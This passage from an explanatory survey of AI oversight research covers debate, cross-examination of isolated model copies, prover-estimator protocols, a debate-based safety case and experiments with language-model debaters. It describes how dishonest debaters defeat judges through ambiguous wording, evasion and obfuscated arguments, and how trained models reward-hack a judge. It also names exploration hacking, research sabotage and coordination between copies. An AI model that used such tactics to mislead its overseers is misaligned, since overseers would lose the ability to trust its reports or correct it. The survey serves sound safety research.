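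The results depended heavily on where the researchers took the activations. When they used eight evenly spaced points in the transcript, the decoded text improved on the verdict in only one of three collections. The decoded text was nearly identical for an honest run and a hacked run of the same task, because both times it described the format of some command-line text. Asking the monitor about hacking first gave the NLA a more relevant activation to describe.

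A very small language model that read the decoded text without training on the task did little better than chance, and larger models recovered more information. The classifier's success therefore shows that the text contained information about hacking, but not that an ordinary reader would notice it. The decoded text also described the monitor's interpretation of the transcript, not what the agent had been thinking. Applying an NLA to the agent would be a more direct test, but it would take too much compute to run on every token of a long task.

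## Debate in which each side questions isolated copies of the other

A monitor reads what the first model writes but usually can't question it. In AI debate, the second model is an opponent that answers back, and each model earns its reward by winning over a judge who knows less than either of them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the basic game:

1. Two models receive the same question, and each gives an answer.
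2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and chooses the model that gave the most true and useful information.
4. One side's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from helping the other.

The debaters can be copies of one model that trains by playing against itself. If one copy leaves out a fact that would hurt its case, the other probably has the same information and can win by stating it, so debate might bring out latent knowledge.

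Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one side can say nothing more to change the judge's mind. The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument instead of covering everything that could be said about the two places. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice can't judge an expert's move but can count the score after two experts finish the game.

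The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One reason to believe this is that an opponent can narrow a large lie down to a small one. Suppose Alice gives a wrong figure for the number of primes up to about a million (2²⁰). She must also give figures for each half of that range that add up to her total, so at least one of them must be wrong too. Bob names the wrong half, Alice divides it again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge, who has only had to add and subtract until then, can check that number. But this requires Bob to know which half is wrong in every round.

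### Trials with human debaters

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the models. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that both debaters understood the subject and the judge didn't. One debater had to be honest, and the other had to defend a worse answer. The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

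The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but confusing problems. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers set the target so high because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, not just a statistical edge. Their early debates fell well short of the target, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each.

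In those early debates, debaters could write whatever they liked, and the dishonest one often avoided answering directly. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density varied within the iceberg. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Dishonest debaters could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then fill in the parts with true statements. The honest debater then had to attack that breakdown and had little chance to make their own case.

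The team therefore divided the debate into rounds with fixed rules. Both debaters wrote at the same time, and each supported a position with two to four claims in at most 250 characters. Each could then object to the other's claims, and the other had to concede or challenge each objection. One challenged objection became the only subject of the next round, and the judge decided the debate based on the last round. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

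These rules made it harder to change the subject, but they also forced people to discuss short claims with little context. The dishonest debater could now exploit vague wording.

### A word with two meanings

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first half, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent challenges the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each defence sounds right because the debater counts 5 in whichever half is challenged.

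| Where "between" puts the number 5 | Three primes between 0 and 5? | Two primes between 5 and 10? | Can the two counts be added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first half only | True | False | Yes |
| In the second half only | False | True | Yes |
| In both halves | True | True | No, because 5 counts twice |

The argument fails under every definition, but the mistake is in a different place under each one. If the opponent has to choose which part to attack before the debater settles on a definition, the debater can always pick one under which the mistake is somewhere else.

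In this case the opponent could ask for a definition. The physics debates were harder. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" includes the air, its displacement doesn't change. If it means only the remaining ice, its displacement increases, but that doesn't make the water spill. "Displacement" also has several reasonable meanings, and explaining these differences to a judge in 250 characters rarely worked.

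### Questions to an earlier copy

Barnes and colleagues dealt with this by adding cross-examination, which works as follows:

1. A debater chooses something the opponent said earlier and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. The question goes to a copy of the opponent as it was just after making that statement. The copy doesn't know what has happened in the debate since then.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters, without consulting the current opponent or any other copy.
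4. The questioner can repeat the question to fresh copies, perhaps ten times, and quote one of the answers to the judge.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends time only on the answers that a debater quotes.

The team's prime-number example begins with a claim that there are nine primes up to 20 (there are eight) and narrows to a claim that there are two between 5 and 10. The honest debater asks a copy of its opponent to define "between 5 and 10" with the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the honest debater attacks the count of two. If the copy had included 5 in both halves, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead, because 5 would have been counted twice.

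The copy has to choose a definition without knowing which part of the argument its opponent will attack. If all the copies choose the same definition, the honest debater can find the part of the argument that is false under it. If the current debater later uses another definition, the honest debater can quote the earlier answer. The judge is instructed to assume that at least one side is completely honest, so a side that clearly contradicts itself should lose the debate.

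A dishonest debater can't reliably avoid contradicting itself by answering at random. Suppose it now says the interval excludes 5, but 30% of its earlier copies say the interval includes 5. If the other side questions ten copies, the chance that at least one contradicts the debater is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

Repeated questions could also hurt an honest debater. If its copies misunderstand a confusing question 5% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Judges would have to distinguish a misunderstanding from a change of story, and the questioner would have no reason to quote the correct answers.

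A copy might also evade the question by saying that neither definition is quite what it meant. Barnes and colleagues hope that the honest debater could then rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the replies as evidence of evasion. A debater also shouldn't be able to rely on a claim that its own copy wouldn't endorse. The researchers found cross-examination promising in several practical examples but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

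### From PSPACE to NEXP

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives one measure of how much cross-examination adds. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They prove that with perfect debaters this judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Ordinary debate can't go further, because a computer could work through every possible debate one at a time, with only enough memory for a single transcript.

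Cross-examination raises the limit to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably much larger. Every "yes" answer to a NEXP problem has a proof that a computer can check, but the proof may be exponentially long. Nobody could read a proof that long or even describe one stage of it in full.

To see why questioning copies helps, suppose a dishonest debater gives a false result for a computation of 2*ⁿ* steps. The computer's memory at each step is too large for the judge to read, so the debater can only summarise it at the beginning, middle and end. Many possible memory contents at the middle may fit the beginning, and many others may fit the end, but none fits both. In an ordinary debate, no reasonable number of questions would show which half contains the mistake.

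With isolated copies, the honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent for any single bit of the computation's memory at any step. A copy from the start of the debate doesn't know which steps are under dispute, so its answers form one fixed record of the whole computation. Because the result is false, this record must contain a wrong step. The honest debater finds it by splitting the record in half *n* times, each time keeping a half that contains an error, and the judge reads only the few bits involved in that step. If the opponent later changes one of those bits, the honest debater quotes the early copy's answer. The copies play the same role as the separated provers in the ELK report, who couldn't coordinate a false story.

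The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The honest debater must be able to find a wrong step in an exponentially long record, and it must also know how its opponent's copies would answer. Irving and colleagues treat their own result as an analogy, since no real model could solve every problem in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies the judge's side of the problem and defines a measure of how few bits of a transcript a judge has to inspect. (There, "cross-examination" means that one debater carries out a computation and the other points to a single step for checking.)

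### Copying a model, and a person

The rule is easy to apply to a language model. Researchers can recreate a copy from earlier in the debate by rerunning the model on the transcript up to that point, then ask it the question. They have to make sure that copies share no notes or memory.

The OpenAI team couldn't copy its human debaters, so it devised substitutes. In one, a debater who received an unexpected answer could take the debate back to the statement in question and replay it from there. This required good faith, because a losing debater could have kept going back forever. In another, which the team hadn't tested when it wrote the report, each debater has a partner who waits outside. The partner reads the debate up to the disputed statement and answers the question the debater was asked. The questioner's partner then tries to guess which answer came from the partner outside, and a correct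 guess wins the debate. A debater who expected to lose could abuse this rule, since a blind guess is right half the time.

Training models under these rules may be unstable. Barnes and colleagues compare the problem to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are identical and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Players who can predict their teammates can also predict their opponents, so neither team can settle on a good strategy. In debate, a dishonest model does better if its copies agree with it but its opponent, which is another copy, can't predict its answers. An honest model has less trouble because its copies can agree by telling the truth.

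Isolation stops copies from adapting their answers to the debate, but they can still all give the same false answer if training has taught them to. The honest debater then has no contradiction to quote and has to find a mistake in a consistent argument.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Identifying the flawed step in an argument can be impossible even when the honest debater is sure there is a mistake. In one of the physics debates, Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go farther. Barnes believed the conclusion was wrong, because without friction it would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't say which step was wrong.

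Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated argument problem and give a recipe for producing such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater chooses a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these steps is false. If A is false, it's the first, and if A is true, it's the second, because F is false. Neither debater knows which one. The dishonest debater can defend each step with another uncertain statement in the same way. After ten rounds, the full argument has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 parts, and only one of them is false. A judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

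Their cryptographic example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test can show that the number has factors without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater says it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows at least one of these statements is false but would have to learn something about the factors to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a judge for long, because it looks so different from an honest proof.

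The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. An honest explanation could also be long and depend on every step. In two honest arguments that the researchers wrote out, less than half of the structure had about 30 parts. At the ends of the branches, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. In both kinds of debate, one side says the argument is sound and the other says there is probably a flaw somewhere. Almost every part the judge checks is correct in both.

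Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater isn't changing its story and doesn't know where the flaw is either. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if it's short enough to check in full or would still hold despite a few mistakes. In complexity terms, the limit on what debate can decide falls from NEXP to MA, a much smaller class. If the debaters can write out the complete argument, a model trained to imitate human judges could check all of it.

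### Giving each claim a probability

Barnes and Christiano had already let debaters state probabilities. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever is closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They therefore used a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes. With a logarithmic score, for example, the honest debater averages the higher score, about −0.10 compared with about −0.18.

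Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, build a whole protocol around probabilities. One model, the prover, answers the question and defends the answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely things are:

1. The estimator gives a probability for the main claim.
2. The prover divides the claim into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them, including how likely they are to be true together.
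3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the main claim of the next round. In the last round, a human judges a claim that is simple enough to check.

The prover earns a reward if the next round's estimates, or the human's verdict, differ from the earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses reward by the same rule if they differ in the other direction. Later rounds count for more, so that an estimator can't gain by lying early and telling the truth at the end.

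Suppose a dishonest prover offers four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model knows which one. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 75% chance of being true. This rejects the main claim without locating the error. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 75% is too low, and a human then checks it, the prover gains 0.25 in three cases out of four and loses 0.75 in the fourth:

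0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

The prover could do better only if it knew where the flaw was. In ordinary debate the opponent has to find the flaw, but here a flaw that nobody can find gives the prover no advantage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator to a code reviewer who may not find a bug but can say where bugs are likely and ask for tests.

### When small doubts add up

An estimator could use the same trick against an honest prover. If all four subclaims are true and the argument needs every one of them, the same estimates would be completely wrong about the main claim but only 25 points off on each subclaim. With 100 necessary subclaims, the estimator would be only one point off on each, so an honest prover would earn very little by pointing to any of them.

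The protocol therefore works only if the prover has a stable argument, meaning that small errors spread over many subclaims can't change its conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has an error with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

| Argument | Error in each supporting subclaim that could overturn it | ρ |
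|---|---|---|
| A proof with 100 steps, all necessary | 1% | 100 |
| A majority of studies, with 50 of 99 in favour | 2% | 50 |
| A majority of studies, with two-thirds in favour | 25% | 4 |

In the last case, two-thirds of the studies are in favour, so a quarter of those, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to remove the majority.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it has a stable argument and can answer all the subclaims. They also prove that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that beats it on average with comparable computing power, even if the argument is unstable. However, a prover with only an unstable argument loses even when it's right. They consider this the safer kind of error. For mathematical claims, where every step matters, they suggest using machine-checked proofs.

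The guarantee does not yet provide a training method. The upper limit on the estimator's size grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so the prover can use only a few per round. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a suitable estimator exists but not that training would find it. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability with conditional probabilities, while the corrected version of July 2026 uses the separate probability of each subclaim.

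### Refusing to argue about fragile claims

Three of the researchers on that correction later developed a simpler protocol. In the version that Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

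Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support her conclusion, when most of the 99 don't. At most 49 can support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 26% chance of picking a false one. If he checks 11 in separate debates, he has about a 96% chance of catching her. But if she claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim is enough to mislead the judge, and Bob's chance of picking it in one check is only 2%.

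The difference grows when each subclaim needs its own argument. With five levels and a 1 in 4 chance at each, about one debate in 1,000 reaches a false claim that the judge can check. With a 1 in 50 chance at each, about one in 300 million does. Alice therefore loses unless she finds a sturdy argument.

Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, and he can use the same method against any opponent. In the 2025 protocol, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. The new protocol's guarantee holds for each question, provided the models repeat the debate often enough. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer human judgments for the same argument if it has access only to people's answers and not to how they reach them. A better protocol for fragile arguments would therefore need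 some other source of information.

Neither protocol deals with the prime-number trick. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) note that a prover could define the same term differently in different subclaims, and a human who judges only the last subclaim might not notice. Cross-examination guards against this but not against obfuscated arguments, and they hope future protocols can guard against both. The 2026 protocol assumes there is no such ambiguity, because it gives each subclaim one definite truth value from the start.

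### What else a safety argument needs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch one for a somewhat superhuman research agent that an AI company trains through debate. The main danger is that the agent will sabotage research, for example by reporting false results. Their argument needs four claims to hold:

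- Training has reached a point where neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
- A model at that point is honest in nearly all cases.
- It stays that honest while people use it.
- The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

A model could undermine the first claim by avoiding certain winning moves, such as a counterargument it is hiding from people, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. Early experiments with trained models have had mixed results. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report misaligned incentives in prover-estimator debate, even though the rewards closely followed the theory. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a form of debate helped on mathematics.

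The second claim holds only if the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments, most of the questions people care about have stable arguments, and human judges have good judgment. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but shared biases won't, and models could learn to exploit them. Even correct verdicts may not be enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win while using its choice of statements to pass on unrelated information.

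To support the third claim, the company keeps training the model through debate while it is in use. The fourth claim depends on where the agent works. In the sketch, the agent runs in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends out a research paper, which has to survive several further debates. The company then resets the data centre.

A low error rate helps only if the errors don't cluster in the same runs. Suppose the agent takes 100 actions per run, 1% of its actions are bad, and successful sabotage takes five bad actions in a run. The agent could average one bad action per run and still succeed in every fifth run, by taking five bad actions in that run and none in the others. Buhl and colleagues therefore require each run to be isolated from the rest. They add that this may not be enough, because copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

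## Experiments in which language models question or debate each other

The OpenAI team developed cross-examination with people as debaters. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) gave both parts to language models, using one to check the other's factual claims. The examinee makes a claim, and the examiner asks questions about it. The same model can play both roles with different prompts.

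The examiner reads the claim and writes questions, which the examinee answers. The examiner can then ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before it rules the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, the examinee claimed that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to have a beard. The examiner asked whether emperors commonly wore beards, and the examinee said no. The examiner then asked whether any records or paintings showed Augustus with a beard, and the examinee said there were none. The examiner ruled the claim incorrect without consulting any outside source.

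Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of four sets of factual questions. The results below, with ChatGPT in both roles, list precision (the percentage of rejected claims that were false) and then recall (the percentage of false claims that the method rejected).

| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether it is sure | 82 / 25 | 80 / 18 | 85 / 29 | 78 / 36 |
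| Telling it to say "I don't know" if unsure | 49 / 52 | 49 / 67 | 63 / 61 | 70 / 61 |
| Majority verdict of three cross-examinations | 87 / 76 | 85 / 81 | 82 / 76 | 87 / 84 |

When asked whether it was sure, ChatGPT usually reaffirmed its false claims, but cross-examination detected most of them. Part of the improvement came from how the researchers scored examinations that ended without a clear ruling. They counted these, about 15% of ChatGPT's examinations, as rejections.

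It's less clear how much the follow-up questions helped. With GPT-3 in both roles, recall was about six or seven points lower for the version without them than for the majority verdict. But a single examination with follow-ups had no better recall, on average, than the version without them, so the voting may have mattered more.

### Errors that survive questioning

The method detects a false claim when the claim contradicts the model's other answers. It works well when the model has guessed, because the model has no settled beliefs to support the guess, but badly when the model's mistakes are consistent with each other. Cohen and colleagues analysed examinations in which the examiner accepted a false claim, and in about 80% of them the examinee had also answered at least one question falsely. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. Under questioning, it repeated the number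 and added that three edges meet at each corner. An octahedron actually has six corners, with four edges at each, but the model's two answers don't contradict each other because both are true of a cube.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common self-consistent errors are. They called an error self-consistent if 15 more answers sampled from the model all meant the same as the original. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent ones.

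This makes consistency checks less useful as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 200 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, and a check catches 80% of the inconsistent errors and none of the self-consistent ones. It catches 160 of 300 errors, or 53%. If a larger model makes only 50 inconsistent errors but still makes 100 self-consistent ones, the same check catches 40 of 150, or 27%.

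Tan and colleagues' results roughly support the assumption that the check catches no self-consistent errors. They tested a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. They scored it by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

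Using a different model as the checker helps because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answers to a second model and trained a classifier on the second model's activations. Combining this classifier with one trained on the first model's activations raised the scores on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

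*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) also found that checking with a second model works better than self-consistency alone, even when the second model is weaker. To save computation, its two-stage method consults the second model only when the first model's answers are moderately consistent. The second model would therefore presumably never check an error that the first model repeats every time.

A later system, *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tries to improve the questions by breaking a model's explanation into short statements and looking for pairs that could produce a contradiction. In one example, a guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction while another hands out flyers. Asked who is giving, the model explained that the donor was giving items, then chose the guest with the flyers. The system produced the question "Is donating items giving?" Human raters gave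 full marks to 45% of the best version's questions and 38% of those that a language model wrote without this help. The experiment did not measure how many false explanations the questions exposed. Villa and colleagues stress that a consistent explanation may still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

### An error is not a secret

A model can also maintain a falsehood on purpose. To someone who reads only the transcript, this can look just like an honest mistake:

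| Why the claim is false | What questioning tends to produce | Does the model have the true answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The model guessed | Answers that clash | Probably not |
| It learned a false fact and others that fit it | Answers that agree | Not necessarily |
| It is maintaining a falsehood | Answers that agree, if it is careful | Yes |

Only the last row is certain to involve latent knowledge, and *LM vs LM* provides little information about it. The examinee can read its earlier answers and keep its later ones consistent with them, which isolated copies can't do. Using a different model as the examiner helps only if that model knows the fact or can work it out.

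In one test, Cohen and colleagues told the models to invent false answers, such as that Fontenay, which is in France, is in Antarctica. With ChatGPT, the examiner rejected 84% to 98% of these claims, depending on the dataset. But Cohen and colleagues did not tell the models to defend these answers under questioning. Every claim in this test was also false, so an examiner that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

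Correctly rejecting a false answer doesn't reveal the correct one. For example, people may learn that Augustus probably wasn't the first emperor with a beard without learning who was. To get information that a model withholds, a method has to make the model state it or find another source for it.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Debate provides such a source if the opponent has the same information. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the arguments. Debaters could quote the story, and a simple program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

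The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question the adviser. They assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | Accuracy with no help | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story scored about 92%, so debate recovered much of the accuracy the judge lost by not reading it. The human results come from 47 questions and 21 judges.

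The mistakes show why an opponent helped. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. The adviser quoted passages that seemed to support its case and avoided those that refuted it. The judges couldn't tell whether an adviser was hiding evidence or there was none. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. The most common reason people misjudged debates was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

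Khan and colleagues also made the models' arguments more persuasive by having the models write up to 32 versions of each and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. The method didn't change the models, so the result is only indirect evidence about what training would do.

Much of the benefit came from the verified quotations. Model judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote, and best when debaters could only quote. Letting debaters argue freely as well as quote helped the side with the wrong answer.

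### Debates without extra information

In early experiments, the advantage mostly disappeared when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate questions from ten standard benchmarks and judge the debates. On all but one benchmark, debate was less accurate than the best result from GPT-4 answering alone. A weaker judge, Claude 2, didn't produce a gain either.

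In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared both kinds of task, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges on nine sets of questions. Debate generally beat consultancy. When only the debaters could read an article, debate also beat having the judge answer unaided, except with the weakest judge. But every judge did better still when it read the article itself.

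On questions without an article, such as mathematics and logic, weaker judges did little or no better with debate than when answering alone. Debate made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate when it judged copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues add that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because half the advisers had to defend a wrong answer.

They therefore also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have given anyway. With a single adviser, judges were about as convinced by wrong answers as by right ones. With an opponent, they were much better at noticing a wrong answer, though somewhat worse at accepting a right one. An opponent is therefore useful for catching sincere errors, which a developer would otherwise reward in training.

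A debater can also expose a mistake without convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates in which their strongest judge chose wrongly. In 11 of them, a logical error by the judge caused the wrong choice, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument.

More recent models have had better results without hidden text. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or visual logic problem and a second model, the critic, decide whether to agree. A weaker judge ruled on the solution. For three of five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score, which averages how well it identifies right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of debate added nothing measurable.

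The other two pairs didn't benefit. Their critics were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked the solutions less often after a critic had commented, taking its disagreement as evidence without verifying it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Still, the explanation is plausible, since a critic can help only if it adds something the judge uses.

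### What debaters and judges already believe

In most of these experiments, the researchers treat the debater with the wrong answer as the liar, even though that debater may believe its answer and the one assigned the right answer may not. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore first measured what the debaters believed. They asked four models moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion repeatedly and in different wordings, and kept only the 145 questions on which every model's position stayed the same across wordings.

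All four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had taken earlier. This somewhat supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, when another model compared individual arguments, it rated those that debaters made against their own positions as clearer and more relevant. The debaters also tended to change sides when a description of the judge suggested a preference for the other answer.

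These questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether debate led judges to the truth. Having a stable opinion about a moral dilemma is also quite different from knowing whether a diamond has been stolen. The judge chose the same side in roughly 80% of repeated trials of a question, whichever models were arguing, which suggests that its own leanings decided many of the debates.

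The same group then studied the judges' beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). They used claims about unfamiliar science and technology, chosen so that about half the judges would start with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters, without any hidden text.

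Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no improvement. With two possible answers, 57.6% is only modestly above chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%. The researchers also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy was higher on that claim too, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

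Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall wasn't statistically significant. Both models started with far more accurate beliefs than the people did, so debate had less to correct. Even so, the results are a reason not to test debate only on models and assume that people would respond the same way.

### Training the debaters

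The debates described so far used models that had not been trained to win them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both to solve mathematics problems, in a role called Alice, and to criticise the solutions, in a role called Bob. A weaker model, whose training had ended, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

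Without Bob, Alice learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice kept most of its accuracy. The training used no answer key, so developers wouldn't have known when to stop, and avoiding the later decline matters more than the small gain at the peak:

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
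|---|---|
| Judge reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between the ordinary judge and an answer key.

The result depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think that, by default, debate training probably teaches models to exploit the judge. They describe similar work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

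Training still improved accuracy when the models were given prompts intended to make them misbehave, and debate gave better results than the judge alone. This is encouraging, but the reward depended only on Alice's final answer, and neither the opponent nor the judge could read a player's private reasoning. Alice could earn the full reward while withholding anything that didn't affect whether the answer looked correct.

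### How far a hidden story resembles latent knowledge

The debates about stories are closest to the ELK problem, because the debaters have information that the judge lacks and one of them has a reason to withhold it. The single adviser that avoids an awkward passage behaves much as a model with latent knowledge might. The improvement when an opponent is added is good evidence that competition can bring out such information, at least when both sides have it.

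But the judge lacked the story only because the researchers withheld it. Anyone could have checked the text, and the judges in both 2024 studies did better when they read it. The story was also written in ordinary language, so the debaters only had to choose which sentences to quote. A model's knowledge about the SmartVault might instead be spread across activations, which contain no sentences to quote.

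The quotation checker makes the difference larger. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could make up another version of the story and the judge couldn't find out. They add that stronger models may have knowledge that nobody can easily cite or verify. In the SmartVault, a checker could most easily verify the camera footage, but if the thief has put up a flawless screen, genuine footage supports the debater who says the diamond is safe.

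The motive for concealment also differs. The researchers told one debater to defend the wrong answer, and its opponent had reason to contradict it. If training had taught a model to hide a fact, a copy would have learned to hide it too. A closer test would take a model with a planted secret, like those in the auditing experiments, and have two copies debate a question whose answer depends on the secret. The copy defending the true answer could win by revealing the secret, but its earlier training would discourage that. If both copies kept the secret, the judge would read a debate that omitted the most important fact.

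## Whether debate can reach knowledge that people lack

Debate could also fall short even if the models keep no secrets and tell no lies. In the original ELK report, Christiano and colleagues assume that debate works as its inventors hope, so that the models honestly explain whatever they can and people learn from them, but argue that it still wouldn't solve ELK. Christiano, one of debate's inventors, had already spent time looking for other obstacles, and he thinks the most severe difficulties are those that remain even under this assumption.

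Debate's job here is to improve the labels that train the reporter. The human simulator, which answers as a person would after seeing the video, does as well in training as the direct translator, which puts the predictor's own understanding into human terms. If debate taught people enough to recognise the flawless screen, their new labels would catch out a reporter that imitates untaught people. The argument against relying on this has four premises:

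1. Labels always reflect some understanding of the world, whatever method people use to produce them.
2. A reporter can match the labels by working out what somebody with that understanding would conclude.
3. The predictor may understand something that the labellers don't.
4. Where the truth depends on that thing, the imitating reporter is wrong and the direct translator is right, but no label records the difference.

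Debate and related methods are meant to make the third premise false by raising people's understanding to the predictor's level. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to do this, each more ambitious than the last.

### Labels from the person who did the tampering

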